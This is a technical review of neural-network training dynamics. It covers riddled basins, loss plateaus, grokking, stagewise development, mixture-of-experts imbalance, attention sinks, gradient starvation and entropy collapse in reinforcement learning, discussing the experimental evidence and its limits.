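Making the change a thousand times larger moved the final networks only about 3% further apart. Even the smallest change led to clearly different weights, so training looks sensitive when measured by the distance between weights. It does not look sensitive when measured by the barrier between the networks, because there was none in any of these cases.

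For language models, more pretraining sometimes made fine-tuning less stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a text transformer, from checkpoints after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two sentence-inference tasks, the last checkpoint produced the highest barriers. They suggest that it had overfitted its pretraining data, but on one of these tasks, QNLI, it still reached the best accuracy after fine-tuning (91%, compared with 89% and 84%). Fine-tuning OLMo, a billion-parameter language model, on mathematics problems also became less stable with longer pretraining.

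### When more precision does not help

In the one-parameter example, changing the starting point by less than 0.001 never changes the outcome of a run that starts at 0.001. Ly and Gong argue that real training can lack any such safe distance. They first posted their paper in October 2025, and a revised version presents the idea as a "candidate" explanation for why training runs are hard to reproduce.

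They measure the fraction f(ε) of pairs of starting points, at most ε apart in each weight, that lead to different outcomes. For small ε, this typically follows a power law:

f(ε) ∝ ε^φ

The exponent φ, called the uncertainty exponent, is 1 when a smooth border separates two basins, so knowing the starting point twice as precisely halves the chance of a wrong prediction. In the four-parameter network from the first section, with its learning rate of 2.7, Ly and Gong measured φ = 0.080, so halving that chance requires knowing the starting point about 5,800 times as precisely (2^(1/0.080)). Fifteen more decimal places of precision would reduce the chance of a wrong prediction only about 16-fold.

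Ly and Gong explain this with riddled basins. A basin is riddled if every neighbourhood of every starting point in it, however small, contains a non-zero volume of points that lead somewhere else. Knowing the starting point more precisely therefore never rules out a different outcome. An ordinary fractal border can also be intricate, but it has zero volume, so almost every starting point is some distance from it and enough precision will identify the outcome.

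Riddling in the small network comes from two kinds of motion. When the two neurons are identical, they stay identical, but training moves chaotically and never settles, and small differences between runs grow by about 13% per step on average. When the neurons are nearly identical, the gap between them shrinks on average but sometimes grows, as in the first section. It grows near certain points where the neurons are identical, and a run that passes close enough to one of these points moves away from identical neurons and reaches a different outcome. Because the motion is chaotic, a tiny change in where a run starts can determine whether it passes close to such a point, even much later.

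The theory requires these repelling points to be periodic, meaning that training started exactly at one would return to it after a fixed number of steps. Ly and Gong inferred that such points exist from stretches of training in which the gap grew, but did not locate any. The gap still grew in 9.8% of 128-step stretches and 0.7% of 512-step stretches. They then confirmed the prediction by mapping the outcomes of a fine grid of starting points, where new structure kept appearing as they zoomed in.

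The structure of the basins depends heavily on the learning rate. In the same slice of parameter space, the basins were not riddled at a rate of 0.1 and only partly riddled at 1. At 3, the chaotic motion was no longer an attractor, and runs near it eventually diverged.

### Which neurons vanish

Ly and Gong then looked for the same signs in about 500,000 deep networks, including VGG, ResNet and BERT models. Their main example is a VGG-12 network with tanh neurons, cut down to 12,036 parameters. It learned to classify MNIST digits with half of the training labels wrong. They used wrong labels partly to speed up stochastic collapse, which makes neurons vanish, and they report the same behaviour with correct labels.

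They recorded which neurons had vanished after 30 epochs and treated each set of vanished neurons as a separate destination. On a grid of 255 × 255 starting points in one plane, they found 1,772 destinations. Nearly all the networks classified new digits well, with an average accuracy of 97.6%. The few whose weights approached zero did no better than guessing.

Ly and Gong measured the uncertainty exponent by perturbing a starting point in an area where many destinations were mixed together, using the same batch order for every run. The exponent was 0.000 ± 0.002 over ten orders of magnitude of the perturbation size ε, both on ordinary processors, which repeat a calculation exactly, and on graphics processors, which may not. Even when starting points differed only in the last stored bit of a weight, 47.7% of pairs ended with different sets of vanished neurons.

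Networks with different vanished neurons might still compute nearly the same function, so Ly and Gong also introduce a functional exponent. They replace f(ε) with a measure of how differently two trained networks behave, such as churn, the share of inputs to which the networks assign different classes. In the VGG-12 example, churn stayed at about 2.9% however close the starting points were, giving a functional exponent of 0.00 ± 0.01. Thirty-one other measures gave consistent results. Two networks with 97.6% accuracy and unrelated errors would disagree on more of the test images, about 4.7%, so the networks in these pairs had a good deal in common.

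A functional exponent near zero means little if churn is tiny. When Ly and Gong fine-tuned BERT to classify film reviews at a very low learning rate, churn was about 0.1% at every scale, so the networks were practically the same. At a near-optimal learning rate, churn averaged 27%. With only two classes, one of the two networks must be wrong wherever they disagree, so their average error rate was at least 13.5%. Some runs may have failed, which would make average churn high even if the successful runs agreed closely.

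Lower learning rates also made outcomes reproducible in the other set-ups, but they usually made training worse. One exception was VGG-12 on MNIST with correct labels, where lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.001 reduced churn from 3.5% to about 0.4% without worsening training.

### Whether the results conflict

It seems odd that batch noise stops affecting the outcome after a few epochs if a one-bit change can still affect it. But the studies separated the runs at different times and used different definitions of an outcome:

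| Study | When the runs separate | What differs | What counts as a different outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankle and colleagues | from initialisation onwards | all later batches | an error barrier of 2% or more |
| Fort and colleagues | from initialisation onwards | all later batches | an error barrier, with predictions measured separately |
| Kwok and colleagues | from initialisation onwards | one change to the weights | a loss barrier |
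| Ly and Gong | mainly at initialisation | one change to the weights | different vanished neurons or predictions |

The two groups' findings are consistent for runs branched at initialisation. Frankle and colleagues found high barriers between these runs for every network except LeNet, and Kwok and colleagues found that changing one weight was enough to make runs diverge.

Later in training, the definition of an outcome matters more. Suppose two networks are identical except for one nearly useless neuron, whose weights have a total size of 0.009 in one network and 0.011 in the other. Ly and Gong count a neuron as vanished below 0.01, so these networks have different destinations, even though they make almost the same predictions and have practically no barrier between them. Such cases could be common. With the settings used for VGG-12, weight decay alone would take about 9,200 steps, or 20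 of the 30 epochs, to shrink the total size of a neuron's weights from 1 to 0.01. Whether a neuron counts as vanished can therefore depend on when it started to shrink, and Ly and Gong expect their map of destinations to change with further training. Churn doesn't have this problem because it depends only on predictions.

However, churn can persist without a barrier. Fort and colleagues found different predictions within a single low-loss region, and the ResNet-50 results show that final weights can differ by almost the same amount for very different perturbations, with no barrier. The region can be settled early while the exact weights and some predictions remain unpredictable.

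Researchers could still disagree about late training. If a basin is riddled, starting points that lead elsewhere lie arbitrarily close to the attractor, so a small late change always has some chance of switching the outcome. The chance can be low, because those points may take up very little of the nearby space. Frankle and colleagues would probably have missed rare switches. If all nine of their combinations stayed in one region and were independent, the true switching rate could still be as high as 28% at the 95% confidence level.

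One could test this by branching the VGG-12 network at many checkpoints, flipping one bit in each copy, and recording the barrier, the vanished neurons and the churn for the same pairs. If barriers disappeared after the first few epochs while the other two measures stayed the same, early commitment and lasting sensitivity would both be right, but about different outcomes. Occasional high barriers after late changes would be much better evidence for riddling if their rate did not depend on the size of the change.

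### The limits of finite precision

No computer experiment can prove that a basin is riddled, because riddling is defined at arbitrarily small distances. A computer stores each weight with a limited number of digits, so an experiment cannot change a weight by less than some minimum amount, and the border between basins might be smooth at smaller scales. With correct labels, churn in the VGG-12 network suddenly dropped to zero at very small ε, which Ly and Gong attribute to floating-point error.

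Ordinary chaos can also make f(ε) look flat in a run of limited length. The VGG-12 runs lasted about 14,000 steps. If small differences grew by an average of 0.16% per step, they would grow ten-billion-fold over the run. That is enough for pairs of runs to end up equally far apart, whichever of the tested distances they started at. The basins could still have ordinary borders at smaller distances.

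The evidence for riddling is stronger in the four-parameter network, where Ly and Gong could check separately for chaotic motion, average attraction and temporary repulsion. They could not directly analyse the stability of the attractors in the deep networks, and they call what they found there "riddling-like".

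## Watching whole training runs: plateaus and sudden drops

The simplest way to study training is to record an ordinary run from start to finish. When the loss curve goes flat, the parameters may have stopped moving, or they may be moving in ways that hardly affect the loss. In the two-layer linear model, the logarithm of the growing pattern's strength rises steadily throughout the plateau. In an ordinary network, nobody knows beforehand which quantity to track, so researchers have mostly looked for one in tasks where they know what the finished network has to do.

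### A plateau in a one-layer transformer

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained small transformers to add neighbouring numbers in a list. Each list had 16 random numbers from 1 to 16. The network had to copy the first number, then give the sum of the first and second, the sum of the second and third, and so on, each modulo 17 (the remainder after dividing by 17). In the main experiments, the transformer had one layer and one attention head. Every training step used 256 new lists, so the network could not memorise its training data.

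The loss barely moved between about steps 50 and 150, then dropped suddenly. During the plateau, the network had already learned to copy the first number, which is the easy part. In the other positions it mostly repeated itself. When this repetition peaked, about 80% of neighbouring outputs were equal, compared with roughly 6% in correct answers. The hidden states, the vectors from which the network computes its outputs, were nearly parallel at different positions. Their average cosine similarity reached about 0.95, where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction. Neither the repetition nor the similarity between hidden states was present at initialisation, so training had produced both.

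The network was moving towards the solution well before the loss dropped, even while the run looked stuck. Gopalani and Hu measured what share of the attention went to the right inputs (the third output, for example, needs only the second and third numbers). This share rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8 over the run. It was already rising during the plateau, while the repetition and the similarity between hidden states were falling.

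Other tasks also had an easy part that the network learned first. When it added numbers of up to four digits, it first learned whether the result began with a 0 or a 1. When it had to reorder a list, it first gave the right items in the wrong order. Training had no plateau when the correct answer was one number repeated 16 times, and a single training step raised the similarity between hidden states to about 0.5. Gopalani and Hu conclude that repetitive outputs are probably easier for a transformer to learn. They leave open why it learns the right attention so slowly.

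### Changing the attention during training

Gopalani and Hu tested whether attention determines the length of the plateau by multiplying the attention on the right inputs by a constant. Multiplying it by 10 from the start made training converge sooner, and the similarity between hidden states peaked briefly at about 0.6. Multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 prolonged the plateau, the repetition and the near-parallel hidden states.

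The solvable models predict an effect in this direction. If the two-factor model outputs c·xy instead of xy, its early growth rate is multiplied by c. That exact factor probably doesn't apply to Gopalani and Hu's experiments, because they used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step according to its recent gradients.

Multiplying the attention also changes what the network computes, so part of the drop in similarity may be a direct effect that involves no learning. In a second experiment that avoids this problem, Gopalani and Hu took the attention weights and embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens) from a trained network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers from random weights. These networks learned much faster, without a significant plateau. When they instead froze the trained embeddings alone, or the trained layers that process each position separately,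 the plateau remained.

Slow learning of attention is therefore the main cause of this plateau. The near-parallel hidden states may be only a symptom. Testing this would require keeping the hidden states apart without improving the attention, then checking whether the plateau still got shorter.

Gopalani and Hu looked for the same signs in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. They had four of the models, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, generate eight tokens in response to each of 100 test questions. The average similarity between hidden states in the last layer was between 0.4 and 0.65 at initialisation and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. Many answers were a single token repeated. In OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion parameters, similarity was about 0.93 at step 150 but only 0.43 at step 600. This suggests that larger models can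 enter a similar state and leave it very early in training. However, Gopalani and Hu did not test an intervention on these models, so the cause may be different.

### Grokking: when only the test score is flat

In grokking, a network quickly fits its training data but does well on new data only much later. The long plateau appears in the test accuracy, while the training loss is already low.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied grokking in a one-layer transformer that learned to add numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low for a long time and approached 100% only after around 10,000 epochs.

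The finished network represents the two numbers a and b as angles, using sines and cosines at five frequencies, and combines these to get the angle for a + b. It then scores each possible answer c by summing cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies w. Every term is largest when c is correct, while for wrong answers the terms partly cancel.

Knowing this, Nanda and colleagues went back through the checkpoints and measured the loss with only the five frequencies left in, then with only those five removed. Both measures changed steadily before test accuracy rose. They divide the run into three phases: the network memorises the training pairs, then it forms the general mechanism, then weight decay removes the memorised solution. Test accuracy jumps only in the last phase. Until then, according to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), noise from the memorised solution hides how well the general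 one works.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, describe a similar sequence in a two-layer network without attention, with one stage of memorisation and two of generalisation. They attribute it to competition between lowering the loss and shrinking the weights. They also study how each neuron comes to use a single frequency, mostly in networks trained on all pairs, which cannot grok because there is no test set. Each neuron starts with a mixture of frequencies. For gradient flow in a simplified model, they prove that each frequency's initial size and how well its phases in the two layers line up determine which one the neuron ends up using. The model's neurons square their input, so each neuron's contribution is a product of three weights, and a small initial advantage grows into a large one, as it does for the attention heads in the solvable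 models.

The memorised solution shows that a state can have low loss without being an attractor. After the network fits the training pairs, weight decay keeps moving the parameters until they leave that state. In the experiments by Nanda and colleagues, grokking did not occur without regularisation such as weight decay, so whether training leaves the memorised solution depends on the training procedure as well as the data. (They also cite a claim that grokking can happen without explicit regularisation.)

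Finding these measures required knowing the finished solution. The five frequencies came from the trained network, and other tasks need other measures. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that how few frequencies dominate the weights is a sign of progress on modular addition, but that for multiplication a better sign is whether the weights favour sines or cosines. If an internal measure stays flat during a plateau, it may be the wrong measure for that task.

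### One learned pattern against another

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (a different group from the one that studied stochastic collapse) (2023) studied BERT, which learns by filling in words hidden from a text. In ordinary runs, the loss drops steeply at a similar point in training. As the drop starts, some attention heads begin to specialise in grammatical relations, such as that between a verb and its object. Soon after, the network becomes much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

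This order suggests that the specialised heads make the later improvement possible. But across 25 BERT models from separate runs, there was no correlation between how closely attention followed grammar and how well the model did on grammar tests. Chen and colleagues therefore intervened during training. They added a term to the loss that either rewarded or penalised attention between grammatically related words. The table gives averages over three runs, and guessing would score 50% on the grammar test:

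| Attention to grammatical relations | Loss, step 100,000 | Grammar test, step 100,000 | Loss, step 300,000 | Grammar test, step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

Permanently suppressing this attention pattern prevented the usual jump in grammatical ability, which is good evidence that the network needs the pattern or something closely related to it. Permanently encouraging the pattern made the loss much worse. This fits the idea that the pattern crowds out other useful ones, but Chen and colleagues measured the loss with the extra term still applied, so the damage could also come from forcing the network to attend to particular words.

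The timing of the suppression is better evidence of competition. When Chen and colleagues suppressed the pattern, the loss dropped at about step 6,000, earlier than in ordinary runs. The network seems to have learned another strategy, which relies more on distant words. The researchers then lifted the suppression at different times. After a short suppression, the grammatical pattern appeared sooner and more strongly than in ordinary runs. If they waited until after the early drop, the pattern's usual sharp rise never came, and the network was worse at step 100,000. Lifting the suppression during the drop gave the worst results. The results were similar when they compared the networks 50,000 steps after lifting the suppression, so having less time to train without suppression does not explain the differences.

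After the suppression ended, all these networks trained on the same loss, so the difference came from the state they had reached by then. One learned strategy can thus block another for tens of thousands of steps, though the block may not be permanent. For instance, the small advantage from suppressing the pattern for 3,000 steps had disappeared by step 300,000. Those networks' predictions still differed more from the ordinary networks' predictions than the ordinary networks' predictions did from one another.

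### Stages in the shape of the landscape

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) use the local learning coefficient in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. Unlike the measures so far, it does not require knowing what the network is learning. It describes how fast the low-loss region around a minimum shrinks as the loss threshold falls. If the volume of nearby parameter settings with loss within ε of the minimum is roughly proportional to ε^λ, the coefficient is λ.

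In the one-parameter example, λ is ½ at both minima because the loss grows with the square of the distance from the minimum. An ordinary isolated minimum with two parameters has λ = 1. The two-factor model also has two parameters, but its λ is only ½ because moving along the curve xy = 1 does not change the loss. A landscape is called degenerate if the parameters can change in some directions without changing the loss, and more degeneracy means a lower λ. To estimate λ, Hoogland and colleagues let the parameters wander randomly near a checkpoint and measure how much the loss rises on average.

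They trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and divided the run at the points where the estimate briefly levelled off. They then looked for changes in the network during each stage:

| Steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The network learned which token usually follows the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learned common short phrases and began to use word positions |
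| 6,500 to 8,500 | Some heads began to attend to the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed, which find an earlier copy of the current token and predict what followed it |
| after 17,000 | No significant change found |

The heads that later formed the induction mechanism began exchanging information in the second stage, before this measurably affected the network's outputs or attention patterns.

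A second, smaller transformer learned to do linear regression from examples in its input. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, its estimated coefficient fell, and a large share of the weights in its final normalisation layer went to zero. By the end of this period, the network computed its outputs from only a few directions in the residual stream, a narrowing that the average loss alone would not have revealed. The network kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones.

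These experiments show only that degeneracy and the network's abilities change at about the same time, despite the word "drives" in the paper's title. Hoogland and colleagues leave establishing a causal connection to future work. The coefficient λ is also defined only at a local minimum, but they estimate it throughout training. They report stable estimates, but λ is hard to interpret while a network is still far from any minimum. The periods of falling λ are also difficult to reconcile with saddle-to-saddle dynamics, in which networks only become more complex.

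### How far the stages repeat

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, tested whether language models go through the same stages when the random seed changes. They trained Pythia models of five sizes with nine new seeds each, which gives ten runs per size together with the original ones. The seed determined both the initial weights and the make-up of the batches. Each run lasted 143,000 steps.

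For every checkpoint, they computed statistics of the weights, such as their overall size, and fitted a model that assigns each checkpoint to one of five hidden states. The table shows when runs moved from one state to the next, in thousands of steps, with the spread across seeds. It leaves out two unusual runs of the largest model. (The running text of the paper puts several of these transitions much earlier.)

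| Parameters | First change | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5 ± 0.7 | 38 ± 3.5 | 72 ± 2.2 | 108 ± 2.7 |
| 31 million | 7 ± 0.7 | 42 ± 2.6 | 69 ± 2.1 | 104 ± 2.0 |
| 70 million | 6 ± 0.6 | 28 ± 3.1 | 58 ± 3.3 | 94 ± 2.5 |
| 160 million | 2 ± 0 | 18 ± 0.8 | 61 ± 1.5 | 100 ± 1.6 |
| 410 million | 18 ± 22.6 | 35 ± 24.1 | 73 ± 20.9 | 114 ± 4.9 |

The timing is very regular in the four smaller sizes and much less so in the largest. This regularity does not prove that training has distinct stages, because a model with five states can also divide a smooth drift into five consecutive pieces, and the learning-rate schedule they shared could make all the runs drift at the same speed.

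Runs with similar timing also end up giving different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds on multiple-choice questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. They suspect agreement peaks early because the networks all start with the same wrong default answer and have not yet learned much.

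The two unusual runs had sudden spikes in the loss and ended with worse scores. They entered the third state too early and never made the normal move to the fourth. They deviated long before their scores fell, so the weights contained an early sign of trouble. This sign was of little practical use as a warning because reliable predictions of the final score needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps. The records don't show whether the two runs were trapped, since nobody branched them to see if a small change to the weights would have returned them to the normal course.

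### Testing a plateau for an attractor

A flat loss curve alone does not show that a run has reached an attractor. Measuring how far the parameters move between checkpoints helps, but it is not enough, because batch noise can keep a run moving around a minimum, and a run can drift along a valley floor without getting closer to a better solution. Movement is stronger evidence that a run is still progressing if it continues in the same direction while an internal measure, such as attention to the right inputs, steadily improves.

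The most direct test is to copy the run at the plateau and push the copies a small distance in different directions. If the plateau is an attractor, the copies should return to it. Near a saddle or hump, a push in the right direction makes the run escape sooner. In the one-parameter example with a step size of 0.1, moving a run from θ = 0.001 to θ = 0.011 makes it reach 0.5 about 25 steps sooner. On a flat valley floor, the copies stay roughly where the push left them.

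The experimenter should use the same optimiser, learning rate and batch size as the original run. Batch noise can make a saddle attracting, so finding a direction in which the loss curves downwards doesn't rule out an attractor. The choice of directions also matters, because noise freed the stuck runs of Zhao and colleagues mainly when it moved the two neurons apart.

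## Feedback loops inside networks: four tested cases

The natural test of whether a pattern reinforces itself is to interrupt the supposed loop. Researchers have done this, with varying success, for four patterns: a few parts of a network come to do most of the computation, attention collects on tokens that carry no content, a network learns one feature of the data at the expense of others, and language models lose variety when they train on their own answers.

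### Favoured experts

A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token and uses only the few with the highest scores. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, observed that the router tends to end up choosing the same few experts every time. They explained this as a loop in which the experts that the router chooses more often get more training and improve faster, so the router then chooses them even more.

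A toy model (an illustration, not taken from the paper) shows how such a loop grows. Take two experts whose scores differ by d, and let the router give the first a share of 1/(1 + e^(−d)) of the data. The two shares then differ by tanh(d/2). If the score gap grows at the same rate as this difference in training,

d′ = tanh(d/2)

If the first expert starts with 52.5% of the data, its share grows to 57% at t = 2, 67% at t = 4, about 85% at t = 6 and over 99% at t = 10. An even split is an unstable fixed point, so runs that start near it move away from it.

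Adding a balancing term gives d′ = tanh(d/2) − cd. Near an even split, tanh(d/2) is about d/2, so the gap grows at a rate of ½ − c. If c is above ½, the gap shrinks from any starting point. If c is 0.45, a small gap still grows, but it stops at a split of about 76 to 24. A weak balancing term therefore moves the attractor closer to an even split but not all the way there.

Shazeer and colleagues tested balancing in a language model with 256 experts, of which the router used four per token. They set the router's weights to zero at the start, so random noise decided the first choices and all experts got about the same load. They then trained with two extra loss terms. One penalises differences in the total weight that the router gives each expert, and the other penalises differences in the number of examples each expert receives. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower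 is better:

| Penalty on unequal weight | Penalty on unequal numbers | Test perplexity | Load of busiest expert, relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 39.8 | 17.8 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 35.6 | 1.47 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 35.7 | 1.15 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 35.7 | 1.37 |
| 1 | 1 | 35.7 | 1.07 |

Without balancing, the busiest expert handled about 28% of all tokens, compared with 1.6% under equal use. The loads were as uneven as if about 25 experts had shared the work equally and the rest had done none. The imbalance had made most of the extra experts useless, and the loss of capacity matches this well, because a model with only 32 experts reached a perplexity of 39.7 in the same study.

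These results show that a large imbalance can grow from an almost even start, and that a small penalty prevents it. They are weaker evidence that the imbalance is caused by differences in how fast the experts learn, because the penalties act on the router directly and would also prevent an imbalance with a different cause. A more specific test would give every expert the same amount of training without constraining the router's preferences.

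*BASE Layers* (2021) comes close to this. It uses an algorithm instead of a balancing loss to give each expert the same number of tokens during training. At test time, each token goes to the expert with the highest score. The experts' loads stayed reasonably balanced, though less so than in models with a balancing loss. Equal training thus seems to keep the router's preferences fairly equal, as we would expect from the loop. But the network did not train after the forced assignment ended, so the result doesn't show whether an imbalance would then have grown.

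According to *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2024), many models now use a balancing loss, and adding noise to the router's scores is also common. Designers therefore try to prevent imbalance from the first training step. It is less clear how easily a model could recover from an imbalance. In the toy model, a strong enough balancing term restores an even split no matter how late it is added, but a real expert gets no training while the router isn't choosing it, and may be of little use by the time it is chosen again.

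### Attention sinks

An attention head gives each token a set of weights over the tokens up to that point and adds up their value vectors in those proportions. The usual softmax step makes the weights add up to 1, so a head cannot give every token zero weight. In many heads of trained language models, most of the weight goes to the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call this token an attention sink. Its value vector is unusually small, so a head that attends mostly to it contributes almost nothing.

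In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024), Guo, Pai and colleagues reproduced this in a one-layer transformer trained on strings of characters. Usually, the next character depended only on the current one, with probabilities estimated from Shakespeare. But after a trigger character ("t", "e" or a space), the next character was a copy of the one before the trigger. The attention head learned the copying, and the layer that processes each position separately learned the other predictions. After an ordinary character, the head could not improve the prediction, and it attended mostly to a marker at the start of the string.

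Guo and colleagues describe a loop between the attention the marker receives and its value vector. If the marker's value vector barely harms the prediction, training shifts attention to the marker from characters whose value vectors do more harm. As the marker receives more attention, training suppresses whatever in its value vector still affects the prediction.

They prove each half separately for a simplified model under gradient flow. In the first half, they fix the marker's value vector so that it adds the same amount to the score of every possible next character, which leaves the prediction unchanged. The marker's attention score, the quantity that softmax turns into a weight, then grows as

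½ ln t

so ten times as much training adds about 1.15 to the score. This is much slower than the early growth of the expert imbalance, and it keeps slowing down. In the second half, they fix a large attention score. The value vector then shrinks to roughly 1/√V of its initial size, where V is the number of different characters. With the 64 characters used here, that is one eighth.

Neither half shows what happens when both quantities change together. Another part of the same theorem describes a family of zero-gradient points that all reach the lowest possible loss. At each point, the marker's value vector exactly cancels what the head picks up from the other characters. The attention score can be any size there, even small, and no gradient pushes it higher. The two quantities can therefore also reduce the pressure on each other to change. Exact cancellation is possible because the theorem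 assumes that the mix of earlier characters is always the same. The mix varies in real strings, which may be why trained models still end up with a large score.

In the full one-layer transformer, the loss was close to its minimum after 1,000 steps. The marker's attention score kept rising, roughly with the logarithm of the step number until step 10,000, then faster until it levelled off around step 100,000. The size of the marker's value vector fell throughout.

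To break the loop, Guo and colleagues replaced softmax with ReLU, so the weights no longer had to add up to 1. The network learned the task within 200 steps, and the marker's attention score did not grow, nor did its value vector shrink. They also cite another group's finding that replacing softmax with a sigmoid prevented attention sinks in language models with up to a billion parameters.

These are good tests of whether softmax is necessary, but they don't isolate the loop. A head with ReLU attention can switch off by giving every token zero weight, so it doesn't need a sink. One could instead keep softmax and freeze the marker's value vector at its random starting value. If the loop matters, the attention score should grow more slowly than in a copy where the value vector can change.

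In transformers with three or more layers, the marker's vector in the residual stream also becomes very large, but this third symptom can be separated from the other two. Training with SGD instead of Adam removed this peak in size but not the attention sinks, so the sinks can form without it, though it may still contribute to them. When Guo and colleagues removed the first attention layer and the layer after it from a trained network, both the peak and the sink in the next attention layer disappeared, but this also removed everything else the two layers computed.

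The evidence from a large model is only correlational. In public checkpoints of OLMo-7B, attention to the sinks in one layer rose quickly to between 90% and 100%. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, the sinks' value vectors shrank while their attention scores grew. This fits the theory, but the measurements come from a single short test sentence, and no one altered either quantity to see whether the other would change.

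A head that is dormant on one kind of text can be useful on another. In Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, Guo and colleagues found a head that attends mainly to the sink on Wikipedia text but to other tokens on computer code. Removing its output hardly affected the loss on Wikipedia but raised it considerably on code. Counting sinks on only one kind of text would therefore overstate how much capacity the network has lost.

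### Gradient starvation

Networks often learn an easy feature of the data and fail to learn others that would also help. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for one possible cause, in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) extended the idea to features that differ in strength.

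The effect comes from the cross-entropy loss. For two classes, let m be the network's output in favour of the correct class. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), and its gradient with respect to every weight contains the factor 1/(1 + e^m). This factor is 0.5 at m = 0, where both classes get equal probability, and 0.018 at m = 4. Once one feature is enough to classify an example confidently, that example has little influence on any weight.

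Suppose every example contains two features, one three times as strong as the other, and the output is m = 3w₁ + w₂. Both weights start at zero and follow gradient flow. At t = 100, the weaker feature contributes 0.69 to the output, compared with 4.57 if the stronger feature were absent.

The stronger feature also starves itself, because the same factor multiplies both gradients. In this example w₁ is always exactly three times w₂, so the imbalance between the features never grows. Gradient starvation is therefore better described as competition for a shared error signal than as runaway growth. (In a deeper network, the layers scale each other's gradients, and an early lead can also grow for that reason.)

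The network can leave the starved state. If the stronger feature disappears from the data at t = 100, the factor jumps from 0.001 to 0.33, and the weaker feature starts to grow quickly again.

Pezeshki and colleagues prove a related result for very wide networks, which behave almost like linear functions of their weights. With two weakly coupled features and weight decay, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. The theorem compares the points where training converges, so it doesn't describe how the difference develops during a run.

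In one experiment, they changed the cause directly. They trained a network with 500 hidden neurons to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points. When the groups overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network learned a curved boundary that used both axes. They then shifted the points slightly, leaving a narrow gap between the groups along that axis. The network could now separate the groups using the horizontal axis alone, and it did not use the vertical one. Training longer, adding weight decay and changing the optimiser made no difference.

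They also propose a remedy, spectral decoupling, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared outputs. The penalty stops the network from becoming extremely confident based on one feature. It can only help if some examples depend more than others on the weaker feature, so it would not help in the two-feature example above, where both features occur in the same proportion every time.

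In their clearest test, a network had to tell coloured handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so a network that read every digit correctly would score only 75%.

| Training | Test accuracy | Accuracy on blank coloured images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 23.7% | 9.4% |
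| Spectral decoupling | 68.4% | 9.4% |
| Ordinary, on grey images | 73.0% | not reported |

In the last column, where the networks had only colour to go on, both networks trained on coloured images followed it and were nearly always wrong. The network trained with spectral decoupling therefore still used colour, but it had also learned to use shape, as one would expect if the strong feature had been starving the weaker one. It was also much less certain of its answers when only colour was available.

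However, the researchers chose the penalty's strength using the test images, as they did for the other methods they compared. They describe the result as a probe of what the method can do, since such images are not normally available during training.

Their test on photographs of celebrities is harder to interpret. The task was to tell blond hair from dark, and blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images. Spectral decoupling raised accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. But this version of the penalty pulled the outputs towards a separately tuned target for each hair colour. These targets could have raised accuracy on blond men just by making the network more likely to answer "blond", even if it had learned no new feature.

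### Loss of variety in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a language model writes several answers to a problem and a checker scores them. An answer's advantage is its score minus the average. Training makes the tokens in answers with positive advantage more likely and those in answers with negative advantage less likely. Since the model generates its own training data, a change in which answers it tends to write also changes what it learns from next.

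Researchers track variety with entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each option. It is zero if one option is certain and 0.69 for an even choice between two. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of training a search agent, reports that average entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. For a choice between two tokens, the odds would go from about 95:5 to about 99:1.

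An example shows why variety can disappear even among correct answers. Suppose a model has three possible answers. A and B are correct, with probabilities of 50% and 10%, and C is wrong, with 40%. The average score is 0.6, so A and B each have an advantage of 0.4. But the model samples A five times as often as B, so A's logit (the number the model converts into a probability) rises five times as fast. When training has reduced C to 1%, A has 96% and B has 3%, and entropy has fallen from 0.94 to 0.19. If A and B had kept their original ratio, entropy would have fallen only to 0.50.

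Part of the fall in entropy therefore comes from the model learning to avoid wrong answers. The rest comes from a feedback loop in which answers that are already common grow fastest.

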